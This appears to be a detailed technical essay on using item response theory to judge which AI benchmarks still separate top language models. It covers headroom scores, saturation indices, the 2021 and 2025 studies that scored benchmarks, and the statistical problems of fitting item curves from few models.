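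These figures treat each fitted difficulty as exact. When Mandujano Reyes averaged the information over the plausible values of each difficulty, the share of near-zero items at the top model's ability fell from 88.0% to 6.5%. The drop shows that much of the apparent flatness at the top depends on difficulties that 12 models are too few to estimate precisely. It doesn't show that the items no longer counted as near-zero are useful, because even a small chance that an item's difficulty is near θ* can raise its average information above 0.0001.

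The same analysis could confidently separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of models. This is surprising, because the standard error of accuracy over 29,309 items is at most 0.3 percentage points. The information I is large for some items even if it is near zero for most, so the intervals may be wide more because of the approximation used to compute them than because of a lack of information.

### Items that repeat one another

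Summing the items' information treats each item as independent evidence. When items violate local independence, as questions about the same passage can, the sum overstates how much each additional item adds.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose n items have identical curves and, among models of equal ability, the answers to any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total score is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. The information shrinks by the same factor, so n items are worth only

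n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 100 items are worth about 17 and 1,000 items about 20. However many items someone adds, the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. Even with ρ = 0.01 the limit is 100, short of the 150 copies of item C in the comparison above.

Real benchmarks rarely have the same correlation between every pair of items. If items are correlated only within small groups, such as five questions about one passage, each new passage still adds information. But an IRT fit that assumes independence will underestimate the standard error.

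### Saturation and stagnation of whole benchmarks

Most leaderboards publish only total scores, so researchers often have to judge without item curves whether a benchmark still separates models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks this way in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark stagnated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated if those models are also approaching its ceiling. A stagnated benchmark can recover if its top models share a limitation that a new kind of model overcomes, as happened on some benchmarks when reasoning models arrived.

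Their saturation index uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the gap between first and fifth place is small relative to the noise, and close to 0 when it is large. The ordinary standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and dividing by n would give the largest ones extremely small standard errors.

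On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. This gives SE = 0.0338, R = 0.30 and S = 0.92, which is in the "very high" category. Using n instead of √n would give SE = 0.0072, R = 1.40 and S = 0.14, which is in the "low" category. The top models are indistinguishable at the 95% level either way, but the category depends heavily on the choice of √n, which has no statistical derivation.

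In the paper's sensitivity check, replacing √n with n largely preserved the order of the benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (S of at least 0.7), including 14 with very high saturation (at least 0.9). Using the full n would lower every index with a nonzero gap, so the count could not rise above 29.

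This count also mixes saturation with stagnation. The definition of saturation requires scores near the ceiling, but the index uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as probably stagnated rather than completed.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 54.5% of benchmarks older than 60 months, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous 24 months. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of items were the properties most consistently associated with saturation in a regression that included others. Highly cited benchmarks were also more saturated, but not significantly so after controlling for age.

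Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because the standard error in the formula depends on the number of items, n. With the same scores but 8,000 items instead of 500, the index for MATH-500 would fall from 0.92 to 0.71. The association is meaningful because larger test sets measure more precisely, but it is not evidence that models take longer to master large benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues found no measurable benefit from keeping test data private and conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 93%. A comparison this small would be unlikely to show whether private data is very helpful or quite useless.

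### What leaderboard scores and item slopes each miss

Suppose the top five models all score 79% on each of two benchmarks. On the first, every model solves the same 79% of the items and always fails the rest. On the second, each model has a 79% chance of solving any item, and every item's curve has a = 1.5. Both benchmarks have the same saturation index, but the items in the first are all in flat regions, while those in the second each have an LEH of about 0.25, so a slightly stronger model should score higher on the second.

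The index also depends on which models are at the top. If five models with the same ability of 2 answered 1,000 copies of item C, they would each score about 50%, and the index would be around 0.9. Yet C has the highest LEH of the five example items, and a model at 2.3 would be expected to score 61%. The benchmark would seem unable to separate better models only because nobody had built one yet. Item slopes can also identify a few useful items in an otherwise flat benchmark, which no index based on total scores can do.

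The index, however, needs no response matrix and no assumption that one ability scale explains all the answers. It can include a closed model as soon as the developer reports a score. Unlike a benchmark's mean LEH, it accounts for the number of items. It also describes an observed gap, whereas a high LEH is a prediction from a fitted curve that may be wrong at exactly the ability that matters. The two are best used together, with the index as a quick first check and the slopes to find out why the top scores are so close together.

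Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined task, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. That may be a good result for someone who needs a model for that task. Right-or-wrong scores may also miss remaining differences between models, since *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that transcripts of correctly solved items still helped to predict performance on harder ones.

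An LEH near zero can mean that the best model either has mastered the item or always fails it, so it helps to report that model's success rate next to the score. The item's discrimination helps identify curves that are flat everywhere.

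## What the score found in 2021 and in 2025

Most published LEH scores come from two studies. Vania and colleagues scored test sets for English language understanding in 2021. Zhou and colleagues scored benchmarks for large language models in a paper they posted in 2025 and published at the AAAI conference in 2026. In both studies, discrimination alone was a poor indicator of headroom.

### How the 2021 comparison worked

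Raw scores don't show which test sets will stay useful, because a score of 80% on yes-or-no questions and a score of 80% on questions with free choice of answer mean different things. Vania and colleagues wanted a single measure that worked across formats. They picked 29 test sets that met four conditions:

- The best reported model did not beat the human score, where one existed, by more than three points.
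- The inputs fit within 512 tokens, the usual limit for models of the time.
- Each example could count as one item with its own score.
- A simple automatic metric could score it reliably.

The first condition was meant to exclude tasks that models had already solved, so even the lowest-scoring test sets in the study seemed unsolved. The filter seems to have been loose, though, since the paper lists the language model RoBERTa-Large as beating the human score by 4.7 points on SQuAD2.0, 6.9 on ARCT and 11.3 on NewsQA.

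Five of the 29 are classification tasks and 19 are multiple-choice tests. The other five use span selection, in which the model answers a question by marking part of a passage. Some test sets had no public answers, so Vania and colleagues used half of the validation data instead. This left a few test sets very small. CommitmentBank has 28 items, COPA has 50 and WSC has 52, compared with 10,000 for SNLI.

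As respondents, the researchers used 18 language models, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on each dataset's own examples. Six were well-known models: ALBERT-XXL-v2, two sizes of RoBERTa, two sizes of BERT, and XLM-R. The other 12 were MiniBERTas, versions of RoBERTa first trained on only 1 million to 1 billion words. The researchers saved each model at 1%, 10%, 25% and 50% of its maximum training, and also kept the version that did best on validation data, which gave 18 × 5 = 90 answers to every item. They included the partly trained versions as weak respondents because answers from strong models alone might have given a poor fit.

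They then fitted all the curves jointly, and ALBERT-XXL-v2 set θ*. The six well-known models come from papers published in 2019 and 2020. The matrix did not include DeBERTa, which had just matched human annotators on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, so the study's θ* was probably a little below the real frontier when the paper appeared.

Another weakness is that they tuned the training settings only for RoBERTa-Large and reused them for every other model. XLM-R scored 91.7% on SNLI, nearly matching RoBERTa-Large's 92.7%. On CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa-Large scored 74.6%, but XLM-R scored only 23.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Such a low score from a strong model suggests that its training run failed. If so, its wrong answers make the items look less closely related to ability than they are.

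### Which test sets had headroom in 2021

Vania and colleagues ranked the test sets by their 75th-percentile LEH. Three came out on top:

- Quoref, a span-selection test in which the model has to work out which person or thing a phrase refers to.
- HellaSwag, the test of choosing plausible endings.
- MC-TACO, which covers common sense about time, such as how long events last and how often they happen.

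SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank had some of the lowest scores. All three test whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Vania and colleagues concluded that performance on them was largely saturated.

The evidence is much stronger for SNLI and MNLI than for CommitmentBank. The CommitmentBank result uses only 28 items, so its 75th percentile depends on about seven of them. If these 28 were a random draw from a larger pool, the observed 75th percentile could easily fall anywhere from the 59th to the 91st percentile of that pool.

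A simpler way to look for headroom would be to compare models with people. Human scores existed for 22 of the test sets. Across these, the correlation between 75th-percentile LEH and the gap between human and RoBERTa-Large scores was only 0.21. A 95% confidence interval for a correlation of this size runs from about −0.23 to 0.58, so the data are compatible with no relation at all or with a moderate one. Here are some of the scores:

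| Test set | RoBERTa-Large | Human | Gap | Position on LEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 78.8 | 100.0 | 21.2 | not in the top three |
| MC-TACO | 55.9 | 75.8 | 19.9 | top three |
| PIQA | 77.6 | 94.9 | 17.3 | not in the top three |
| Quoref | 78.7 | 93.0 | 14.3 | top three |
| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 95.6 | 11.5 | top three |
| CommitmentBank | 90.5 | 95.8 | 5.3 | among the lowest |
| MNLI | 89.7 | 92.0 | 2.3 | among the lowest |

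WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to, has the largest human gap of the 22 but isn't in the top three on LEH. HellaSwag is in the top three but has only the tenth-largest gap. The two measures differ because the human gap counts every item that people solve and the model doesn't, whether or not a slightly better model would solve it. The human gap may still be a better guide to how far models have to go in the long run.

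### Hard items, steep items and items with headroom

Of the five test sets with the hardest items (SQuAD2.0, NewsQA, QuAIL, ARC-Challenge and MC-TACO), only MC-TACO was also in the top three on LEH. QuAIL and ARC-Challenge combined high difficulty with moderate discrimination. So did ANLI, whose creators had people write examples to fool a model. A harder test set therefore didn't necessarily separate strong models from weak ones, let alone strong models from each other.

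Discrimination was no better as a guide, because most of the steepest items were very easy or very hard. When Vania and colleagues plotted discrimination against difficulty, the points formed a half-moon in most test sets, but the steep items were not always at the same end:

- In SNLI, MNLI and MCScript, the steep items were mostly easy.
- In HellaSwag, MC-TACO, CommonsenseQA, QuAIL and ARC-Challenge, many steep items were hard.
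- NewsQA, SQuAD2.0 and MRQA-NQ had steep items at both ends.

An easy, highly discriminating item can tell a half-trained MiniBERTa from a fully trained BERT, but ALBERT-XXL-v2 and any successor would both get it right. SNLI can therefore contain many highly discriminating items and still have little headroom. A hard, highly discriminating item is useful only if its difficulty is close to θ*. HellaSwag and MC-TACO seem to have had many such items. QuAIL and ARC-Challenge also had clusters of hard, highly discriminating items but didn't reach the top three, perhaps because more of those items were well above ALBERT-XXL-v2's ability. RoBERTa-Large scored only 37.5% on ARC-Challenge, which is consistent with that explanation.

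WinoGrande, a larger relative of WSC, was the one exception to the half-moon, and was difficult for all the models.

The span-selection test sets had the highest discrimination of any format, probably because a passage contains so many possible answers that a weak model seldom guesses the right one. The fitted guessing floors for these sets were low. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was at the other extreme. About 56% of its items had a floor above 0.5, which more than halves the highest LEH they can have.

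But only one of the five span-selection sets, Quoref, reached the top three on LEH. Vania and colleagues also warn against treating span selection as the best test of understanding. Other researchers had worried that it seldom requires reasoning, because the answer must already be in the passage.

### What high headroom left open

An item can separate models for reasons mostly unrelated to the skill the benchmark is named for. Vania and colleagues read the 20 easiest, hardest, most discriminating and least discriminating items from five test sets. Some of their findings suggest that models were falling back on a default answer.

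In BoolQ, the answer to all 20 of the hardest items and all 20 of the most discriminating items was "false", the less common answer, while the answer to 19 of the 20 easiest was "true". A weak model that nearly always answers "true" would produce this pattern, and the "false" items would then separate models with this bias from models without it.

MC-TACO shows something similar, although it was one of the three leaders on LEH. Each question comes with several proposed answers, and the model has to mark each one true or false. In the 20 easiest items, every proposed answer was false, which is the more common label. The hard items had at least some true answers. One of the hardest asks what time of day the Beatles gave a press conference about a film, and the answer key accepts all four proposed times, including 6 a.m. A model might get this right by answering "true" more often, without having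 a better sense of time.

Vania and colleagues say explicitly that their ranking is not a recommendation to work on Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO. They did not check whether the test sets measure their intended skills, or whether those skills matter. They suggest that low headroom may mean that a skill is largely solved, or that the test set does not isolate it well, for instance because models can use accidental clues in the data. In the second case, researchers who still care about the skill would need a new test set.

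They also recommend repeating the analysis as models and datasets change, which makes sense because every score depends on θ*. The scores stayed similar when they refitted the curves without their strongest models, but that test of stability doesn't show what happened when better models arrived.

### Eleven language model benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues used 12 language models, without fine-tuning them on each benchmark. Eight were strong for their time: 360GPT2-Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Doubao-pro, Gemini-1.5, Hunyuan-Turbo, Moonshot-v1, Qwen-Plus and Yi-Lightning. They added four weaker ones, Vicuna-7B-v1.3, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Gemma-2B-it, for the same reason that the 2021 study included half-trained models. The 12 models date from about 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

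The 11 benchmarks contain 41,871 items, 58% of them from MMLU and HellaSwag. The fit used the four-parameter curve, and neural networks estimated its parameters. The table gives each benchmark's averages, with its ranks on discrimination and LEH in brackets.

| Benchmark | Items | Mean difficulty | Mean discrimination | Mean LEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 0.19 | 0.86 (11) | 0.0142 (1) |
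| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 800 | 0.65 | 1.07 (10) | 0.0145 (2) |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short facts) | 3,000 | 0.27 | 1.45 (3) | 0.0089 (3) |
| MBPP (programming) | 500 | −0.35 | 1.36 (6) | 0.0071 (4) |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | −0.84 | 1.20 (9) | 0.0067 (5) |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | −0.60 | 1.38 (5) | 0.0057 (6) |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | −0.24 | 1.58 (1) | 0.0054 (7) |
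| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 10,042 | −1.04 | 1.29 (7) | 0.0047 (8) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | −0.64 | 1.45 (4) | 0.0046 (9) |
| ARC-C (school science) | 295 | −1.16 | 1.28 (8) | 0.0041 (10) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | −0.79 | 1.53 (2) | 0.0038 (11) |

The published ranking puts GPQA Diamond first and TheoremQA second, but in the averages that Zhou and colleagues give in the longer version of the paper, TheoremQA is ahead by 0.0003. This difference is too small to matter, so the two can be treated as tied. Both are well ahead of Chinese SimpleQA in third place.

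Benchmarks that rank high on discrimination tend to rank low on LEH. GPQA Diamond is last on discrimination and first on LEH, and GSM8K is second on discrimination and last on LEH. Across all 11 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two is −0.51, which could be due to chance with so few benchmarks. The rank correlation between difficulty and LEH is 0.77, which is harder to attribute to chance.

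Difficulty is a better guide in 2025 than it was in 2021 because nearly all the items are too easy for the best models. Zhou and colleagues report that item difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 have abilities well above 3.0. When every item is below θ*, a harder item is always closer to it. In 2021, some of the hard items were probably above θ*, where a harder item is further away.

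### Why GPQA Diamond came first and GSM8K last

The averages in the table show what drives the difference. An item with GSM8K's average parameters would have a slope of 0.29 at its steepest point, compared with only 0.11 for an item with GPQA Diamond's. The GSM8K item would be much better at separating models with ability around −0.8.

Above an ability of about 0.7, the order reverses. At ability 3, a conservative proxy for the top models' ability, the GPQA item has a slope of 0.032 and the GSM8K item has a slope of 0.0036.

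It would be natural to credit this to GPQA Diamond being harder, but that is only part of the explanation. Here is what happens to the GSM8K item at ability 3 if we change one parameter at a time:

| Imaginary item | Slope at ability 3 |
|---|---|
| GSM8K averages | 0.0036 |
| with GPQA Diamond's difficulty | 0.016 |
| with GPQA Diamond's discrimination | 0.024 |
| GPQA Diamond averages | 0.032 |

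Lowering the discrimination helps more than raising the difficulty. Much of the headroom in GPQA Diamond's items comes from curves that rise slowly and so are still rising well above the items' difficulty. The formula for LEH predicts this trade-off between steepness and distance. So although GPQA Diamond ranks first, its items separate top models only a little, while GSM8K's hardly separate them at all. An item with GSM8K's discrimination and a difficulty near θ* would separate them far better than the items in either benchmark.

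The calculation is only approximate, because the average of many slopes is not the slope of an average item. The actual mean LEH scores differ in the same direction, but by a factor of 3.7 rather than 9.

Zhou and colleagues also add up each benchmark's ranks on six properties into an overall ranking, with Chinese SimpleQA first and GPQA Diamond fifth. This ranking does not measure headroom, because it favors high discrimination, which tends to go with low LEH in these data, and also counts the guessing floor and the upper limit. GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA have the lowest average upper limits, 0.64 and 0.50, which may point to flaws in their questions.

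### How saturated were the benchmarks?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the generally low LEH scores that saturation is widespread. This seems right, but the raw scores are weak evidence for it because LEH depends on the unit used to measure ability.

Their unit of ability appears to be small. When Mandujano Reyes refitted 70% of the same data with the same kind of network, the abilities of the 12 models ran from −7.43 to 6.78, and the middle half lay between −1.64 and 3.47. A bell-shaped distribution with that middle half would have a standard deviation of about 3.8. Rescaling such a fit to the usual standard deviation of 1 would make every slope about 3.8 times as large. This would raise GPQA Diamond's mean LEH from 0.0142 to about 0.054 with no change in the models or the items.

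A fairer test is to divide each benchmark's mean LEH by the steepest slope its average item could have, a(d − c)/4. This ratio does not depend on the unit, because changing the unit changes both values by the same factor. The mean slope at θ* is about 13% of the maximum for GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, 3.4% for MMLU, 1.9% for ARC-C and 1.3% for GSM8K. These low ratios support the finding of saturation.

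The ranking also ignores how many items each benchmark has. Zhou and colleagues give a mean Fisher information of 0.0014 per item for GPQA Diamond and 0.0008 for MMLU. Assuming they calculated it at θ*, as they did LEH, the totals are:

- GPQA Diamond: 198 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.28, for a standard error of about 1.9 units of ability.
- MMLU: 14,042 × 0.0008 ≈ 11, for a standard error of about 0.3.

GPQA Diamond, which has the best items, would therefore place a top model much less precisely than MMLU, which ranks fifth. It would take about 8,000 items like GPQA Diamond's to match MMLU. The sums assume that the items are independent and the curves correct, and both assumptions probably inflate MMLU's total more, because small errors add up over so many items. Still, the total is the better guide for choosing a benchmark to run as it stands, and the mean for deciding what kind of items to write.

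Zhou and colleagues also found unusually high guessing floors for some items. One four-option psychology question had a floor of 0.75. They suggest that models may have seen such items in training. Whatever the cause, an item with a floor that high has little headroom at any ability level.

### What can be compared between the two studies

The LEH values themselves can't be compared. The two fits have different units of ability, different best models and nothing that links their scales. Other differences add to this:

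| | 2021 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18 models at five stages of training | 12 models |
| Date of the strong models | 2019–2020 | about 2024 |
| How models learned the task | fine-tuning on each dataset | no fine-tuning on each dataset |
| Curve | three parameters | four parameters |
| Summary of a test set | 75th percentile | mean |

Ranks are safer to compare, though each is a position among a particular group of test sets. HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (ARC-C in the later study) appear in both studies. HellaSwag was among the top three of 29 in 2021 and came eighth of 11 in 2025. ARC-Challenge was among the hardest in 2021 and the easiest of the 11 in 2025. We would expect both changes if models had improved while the difficulty of the test sets stayed the same. But the studies used different selections of items, with 1,172 from ARC-Challenge in the first and 295 in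 the second, and the other test sets in the ranking had changed too.

The studies disagree about how discrimination relates to difficulty. Vania and colleagues found the most discriminating items at the extremes of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that discrimination tends to be lower there, and they attribute the low average discrimination of GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA partly to this. The benchmarks may really differ in this way. However, models nearly all get the same result on very easy and very hard items, so the data provide little information about those items' discrimination, and the estimates depend heavily on the fitting method. Neither pattern is safe to treat as a general law about benchmarks.

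The studies' shared finding depends less on these choices. In both, test sets with many steep items could have little headroom, because the items' curves were steep outside the ability range of future top models.

### Models released in 2026

There seem to be no published LEH scores for models released in 2026. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* fits item curves to models from late 2025 and early 2026, but doesn't calculate LEH from those curves.

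The closest equivalent is a study of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) fitted two-parameter curves to 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice items. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest estimated ability, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The items' total Fisher information peaked at an ability of −0.35, close to the ability of most of the models, and dropped sharply above 0, a level that only the two or three strongest models exceeded.

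This is surprising for such a hard benchmark. The average item had a success rate of 17%, and half of the items had difficulties above 0.41. If the fit is right, the chance of a correct answer on many of the hard items does not rise steeply with ability near the level of the best models, as in some of the 2021 test sets.

The fit may be wrong, however. The peak moved when the fit started from different random points, and between 14% and 26% of the items had fitted discriminations above 5, which Sharma and colleagues reduced to 5. They also removed 85 items that every model had failed, so their curves can't show whether any of those items would start to separate models just above the current best. The curves also have no guessing floor, although every item was multiple-choice.

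Engineering items were the hardest of any subject area (median difficulty 1.65) and had the lowest discrimination (median 0.77). Engineering also had the largest share of its information above an ability of 0, at 69%, compared with about 41% for mathematics. This resembles the 2025 results for GPQA Diamond, where hard items with shallow curves also kept the most of their value for strong models. However, there were only 18 engineering items, and Sharma and colleagues consider groups of fewer than 30 too small for a separate fit.

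## Fitting the curves from a small number of models

The slope at θ* is the hardest part of an item's curve to estimate. Since θ* is by definition the highest ability in the data, there are no answers from models above it, and only a few from models just below it. The fit assumes that the curve is logistic, so the answers of weaker models also help determine the slope at θ*.

### How many models a slope needs

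Item C, with a = 1.5, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 1, has an LEH of 0.375 when θ* = 2. If the abilities of N models are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we know them exactly, the standard error of the estimated LEH is about 1.18/√N. We know the abilities nearly exactly if each model has answered thousands of items.

| Models | Standard error of LEH | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
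| 12 | 0.34 | includes slopes below zero |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.34 to 0.41 |

Tests for people tend to have thousands of test-takers, while benchmark studies often have about a dozen to a hundred models. With 100 models, we could barely tell item C from one with half its headroom.

For an item with the same curve centred on b = 0, we would need only about half as many models to estimate the slope at its centre equally precisely. This comparison understates how much harder estimation is at the top of the scale, because it assumes the curve is logistic. If we trusted only models within half a unit of each item's centre, we could use 38% of the models for the item at 0, but only 6% for the item at 2.

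Querying the same models repeatedly can reduce the noise in their answers, but *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that it doesn't add respondents. If the best model solves an item in 10 of 20 attempts, we know that its chance of success is somewhere near 50%, but we need other strong models to estimate how fast that chance rises with ability.

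Recording the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, instead of only whether it was right, gives more information per model. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models scored right or wrong. Adding 50 models with recorded probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. The gain depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the simulations assumed a noise level. These probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, and models that reason before answering have no direct equivalent, so such data is probably hardest to get for the models near θ*.

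### Models from the same families

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) write in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the data that standard fitting methods were built for. They note that benchmarks have few models and many items, and that the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. A cluster of weak models and a cluster of strong ones can leave a long stretch of the ability scale with no models on it.

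Counting models can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted curves to 1,000 models from a public leaderboard. Of these, 869 were distinct, and they covered only 50 combinations of family and size.

Suppose 100 models come from ten families of ten, and that within a family the answers to an item have a correlation of 0.3 beyond what ability explains. The earlier formula for correlated items also applies to models, so each family gives as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7 independent models. All 100 together give as much as about 27, which makes the standard errors nearly twice as large as they would be with 100 independent models.

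It isn't clear how strong such correlations are in practice. Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against the average probability of a right answer on one MMLU subject, and models derived from Mistral mostly fell in a separate band. This suggests that different items are easy for different families. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of 15 small models making rough numerical estimates were not distinguishably more correlated within families than between them. Fifteen models include few pairs from the same family, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

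With enough models, at least the difficulty estimates become stable. Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 models at random into two groups of 500, and the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.992. Given how widely the difficulties varied, this implies a typical error of about 0.2 units in each group. That is small for most purposes, but for an item with a = 3 and a difficulty one unit below θ*, an error of 0.2 in either direction can put the estimated LEH anywhere between 0.08 and 0.23. A random split also puts models from the same family in both groups, so this check can't detect errors that a whole family causes.

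### How the 2021 study fitted its curves

The 90 respondents in the 2021 study came from only 18 models. Vania and colleagues fitted the curves with variational inference, a fast approximation to Bayesian estimation. A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before anyone sees the answers. It combines the prior with the answers to give a posterior, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. Computing the exact posterior is impractical for tens of thousands of items, so the method approximates it:

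1. Give every ability and every item parameter its own bell curve, with an adjustable centre and width. For discrimination the bell curve is on log a, and for the guessing floor it is on the log-odds of c, which keeps c between 0 and 1.
2. Score the whole set of bell curves by how well values drawn from them predict the answers, minus a penalty for departing from the prior. This score is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.
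3. Adjust the centres and widths to raise the score.

The approximation uses a separate bell curve for each parameter, so it can't represent trade-offs between them. For example, a steep item curve with a nearby difficulty may fit the item's answers as well as a shallow one with a distant difficulty. Because the approximation treats steepness (a) and difficulty (b) as unrelated, it tends to understate the uncertainty.

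With so few models, the priors matter a great deal. Vania and colleagues used a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for ability, difficulty and the log-odds of c. Earlier work had given the item parameters a prior variance of 1,000, which barely constrains them, but the team ran into degenerate runs (fits that broke down) and chose the narrower prior. For log a they used an even narrower one, trying standard deviations from 0.25 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05 and keeping the one with the highest ELBO after excluding degenerate runs.

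A standard deviation of 0.25 puts 95% of the prior for a between 0.61 and 1.63, and one of 0.5 puts it between 0.38 and 2.66. Since LEH can't exceed a/4, the narrowest prior makes scores above about 0.41 unlikely before any model has answered, while the widest allows scores up to about 0.67. The prior for the guessing floor c is centered at 0.5, twice the rate of blind guessing on a four-option question. If even weak models solve an item, their answers provide little information about c, so the estimate stays near 0.5, which halves the item's maximum LEH.

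Vania and colleagues also divided each item's log-likelihood, its contribution to the fit, by the number of items in its test set. Otherwise SNLI's 10,000 items would have counted far more towards the shared ability scale than CommitmentBank's 28. This weighting gives one CommitmentBank item as much influence as about 357 SNLI items. If it applies to the answers but not to the penalty for departing from the prior, it also pulls the estimates for items from large test sets much harder towards the prior.

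### What partly trained models can show about the top

Weak models and partly trained checkpoints (versions of a model saved during its training) widen the range of abilities, which helps in estimating the guessing floor and the curves of easy items. They are much less useful for items hard enough to have headroom.

A checkpoint with ability −1 should fail item C 95.3% of the time if a = 1, 98.9% if a = 1.5, and practically always if a = 3, so one failure is expected in all three cases. The chance that 50 such checkpoints all fail is 9% if a = 1, 58% if a = 1.5, and 99% if a = 3. Fifty failures would therefore make a = 1 less plausible, but would hardly help distinguish a steep curve (a = 1.5) from a very steep one (a = 3). This distinction matters because, when b = θ*, LEH is twice as high for a = 3 as for a = 1.5.

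Checkpoints may also differ from one another in ways that future top models will not. A model at 1% of its training on a task may not have learned the answer format yet, or may still give the most common answer every time. An item could have a steep curve because it separates such a model from the finished one. ALBERT-XXL-v2 had already overcome both problems, so its successors would have to improve in some other respect. The fit nevertheless puts both kinds of improvement on one scale and uses the lower part of the curve to estimate the slope at the top.

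Leaving out the weak respondents isn't a good solution either, because many more items would then get the same result from every model.

### Items that leave the slope undetermined

Suppose every model fails an item, and θ* = 2. With b = 4, a curve with a = 1.5 gives the best model a 95% chance of failing, and a curve with a = 3 gives it a 99.8% chance. Both fit the answers well, but the LEH is 0.068 for the first and 0.007 for the second. A curve with b = 10 fits even better and has practically no headroom. When all the models fail or all succeed, their answers don't constrain the discrimination, so the prior determines it.

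In the 2021 data, 4% of the items had unanimous answers. They appeared in 13 of the 29 test sets, and in NewsQA every model failed the same 16% or so of the items. Vania and colleagues refitted the curves without the unanimous items and compared the 75th-percentile LEH of the test sets. The correlation with the original scores was 0.989 and the median change was 0.006, so they kept the items in. This is good evidence that unanimous items did not distort the comparison of test sets, but it provides little information about the LEH of the unanimous items themselves, since removing a few items from a test set seldom moves its 75th percentile much.

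The opposite pattern, where every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, also causes problems. Items 2, 3 and 4 in the invented matrix at the start are examples. A step fits these answers perfectly, so making the curve steeper always improves the fit, and without a prior the estimate of a grows without limit.

LEH can then be too high or far too low. In one example, only the best model, at ability 2, solves an item. The runner-up is at 1.4, and the difficulty is set halfway between them, at b = 1.7.

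| Discrimination a | Chance of these two models' answers | LEH at θ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 37% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 99.5% | 0.05 |

As a increases, the answers become more probable, while LEH rises and then falls sharply because the best model ends up on the flat part of the curve above the step. If b were 1.95 instead, the curve with a = 20 would have an LEH of 3.9. The answers are compatible with nearly any slope at θ*. The score therefore depends mostly on the priors for a and b when only the best model solves an item, even though such items look like ideal candidates for headroom.

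Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how unreliable high discrimination estimates can be. For each of eight safety benchmarks, they split up to 192 models into two halves, fitted two-parameter curves to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without a prior, these items kept 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench (both are sets of harmful requests). With priors on the item parameters, the figures were 68% and 76%. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates selects for overestimates, and a prior reduces this but doesn't remove it. The LEH of a benchmark's highest-LEH items will probably drop similarly when it is re-estimated on other models.

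Extra parameters make the curves harder to fit. Using about 170 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, by one common criterion, adding a guessing floor improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter on only one of the eight benchmarks, and adding an upper limit never did. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter curve fit worse than the three-parameter curve. This can't happen if the fitting works properly, because the three-parameter curve is a special case of the four-parameter one.

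### The neural version: PSN-IRT

Zhou and colleagues fitted four-parameter curves with only 12 models. Their method, PSN-IRT (Pseudo-Siamese Network for Item Response Theory), uses two neural networks of three layers each. One takes the identity of a language model and outputs its ability θ. The other takes the identity of an item and outputs a, b, c and d. The four-parameter formula uses these values to calculate the model's chance of answering the item correctly, and training adjusts both networks to bring the predicted chances closer to the observed answers.

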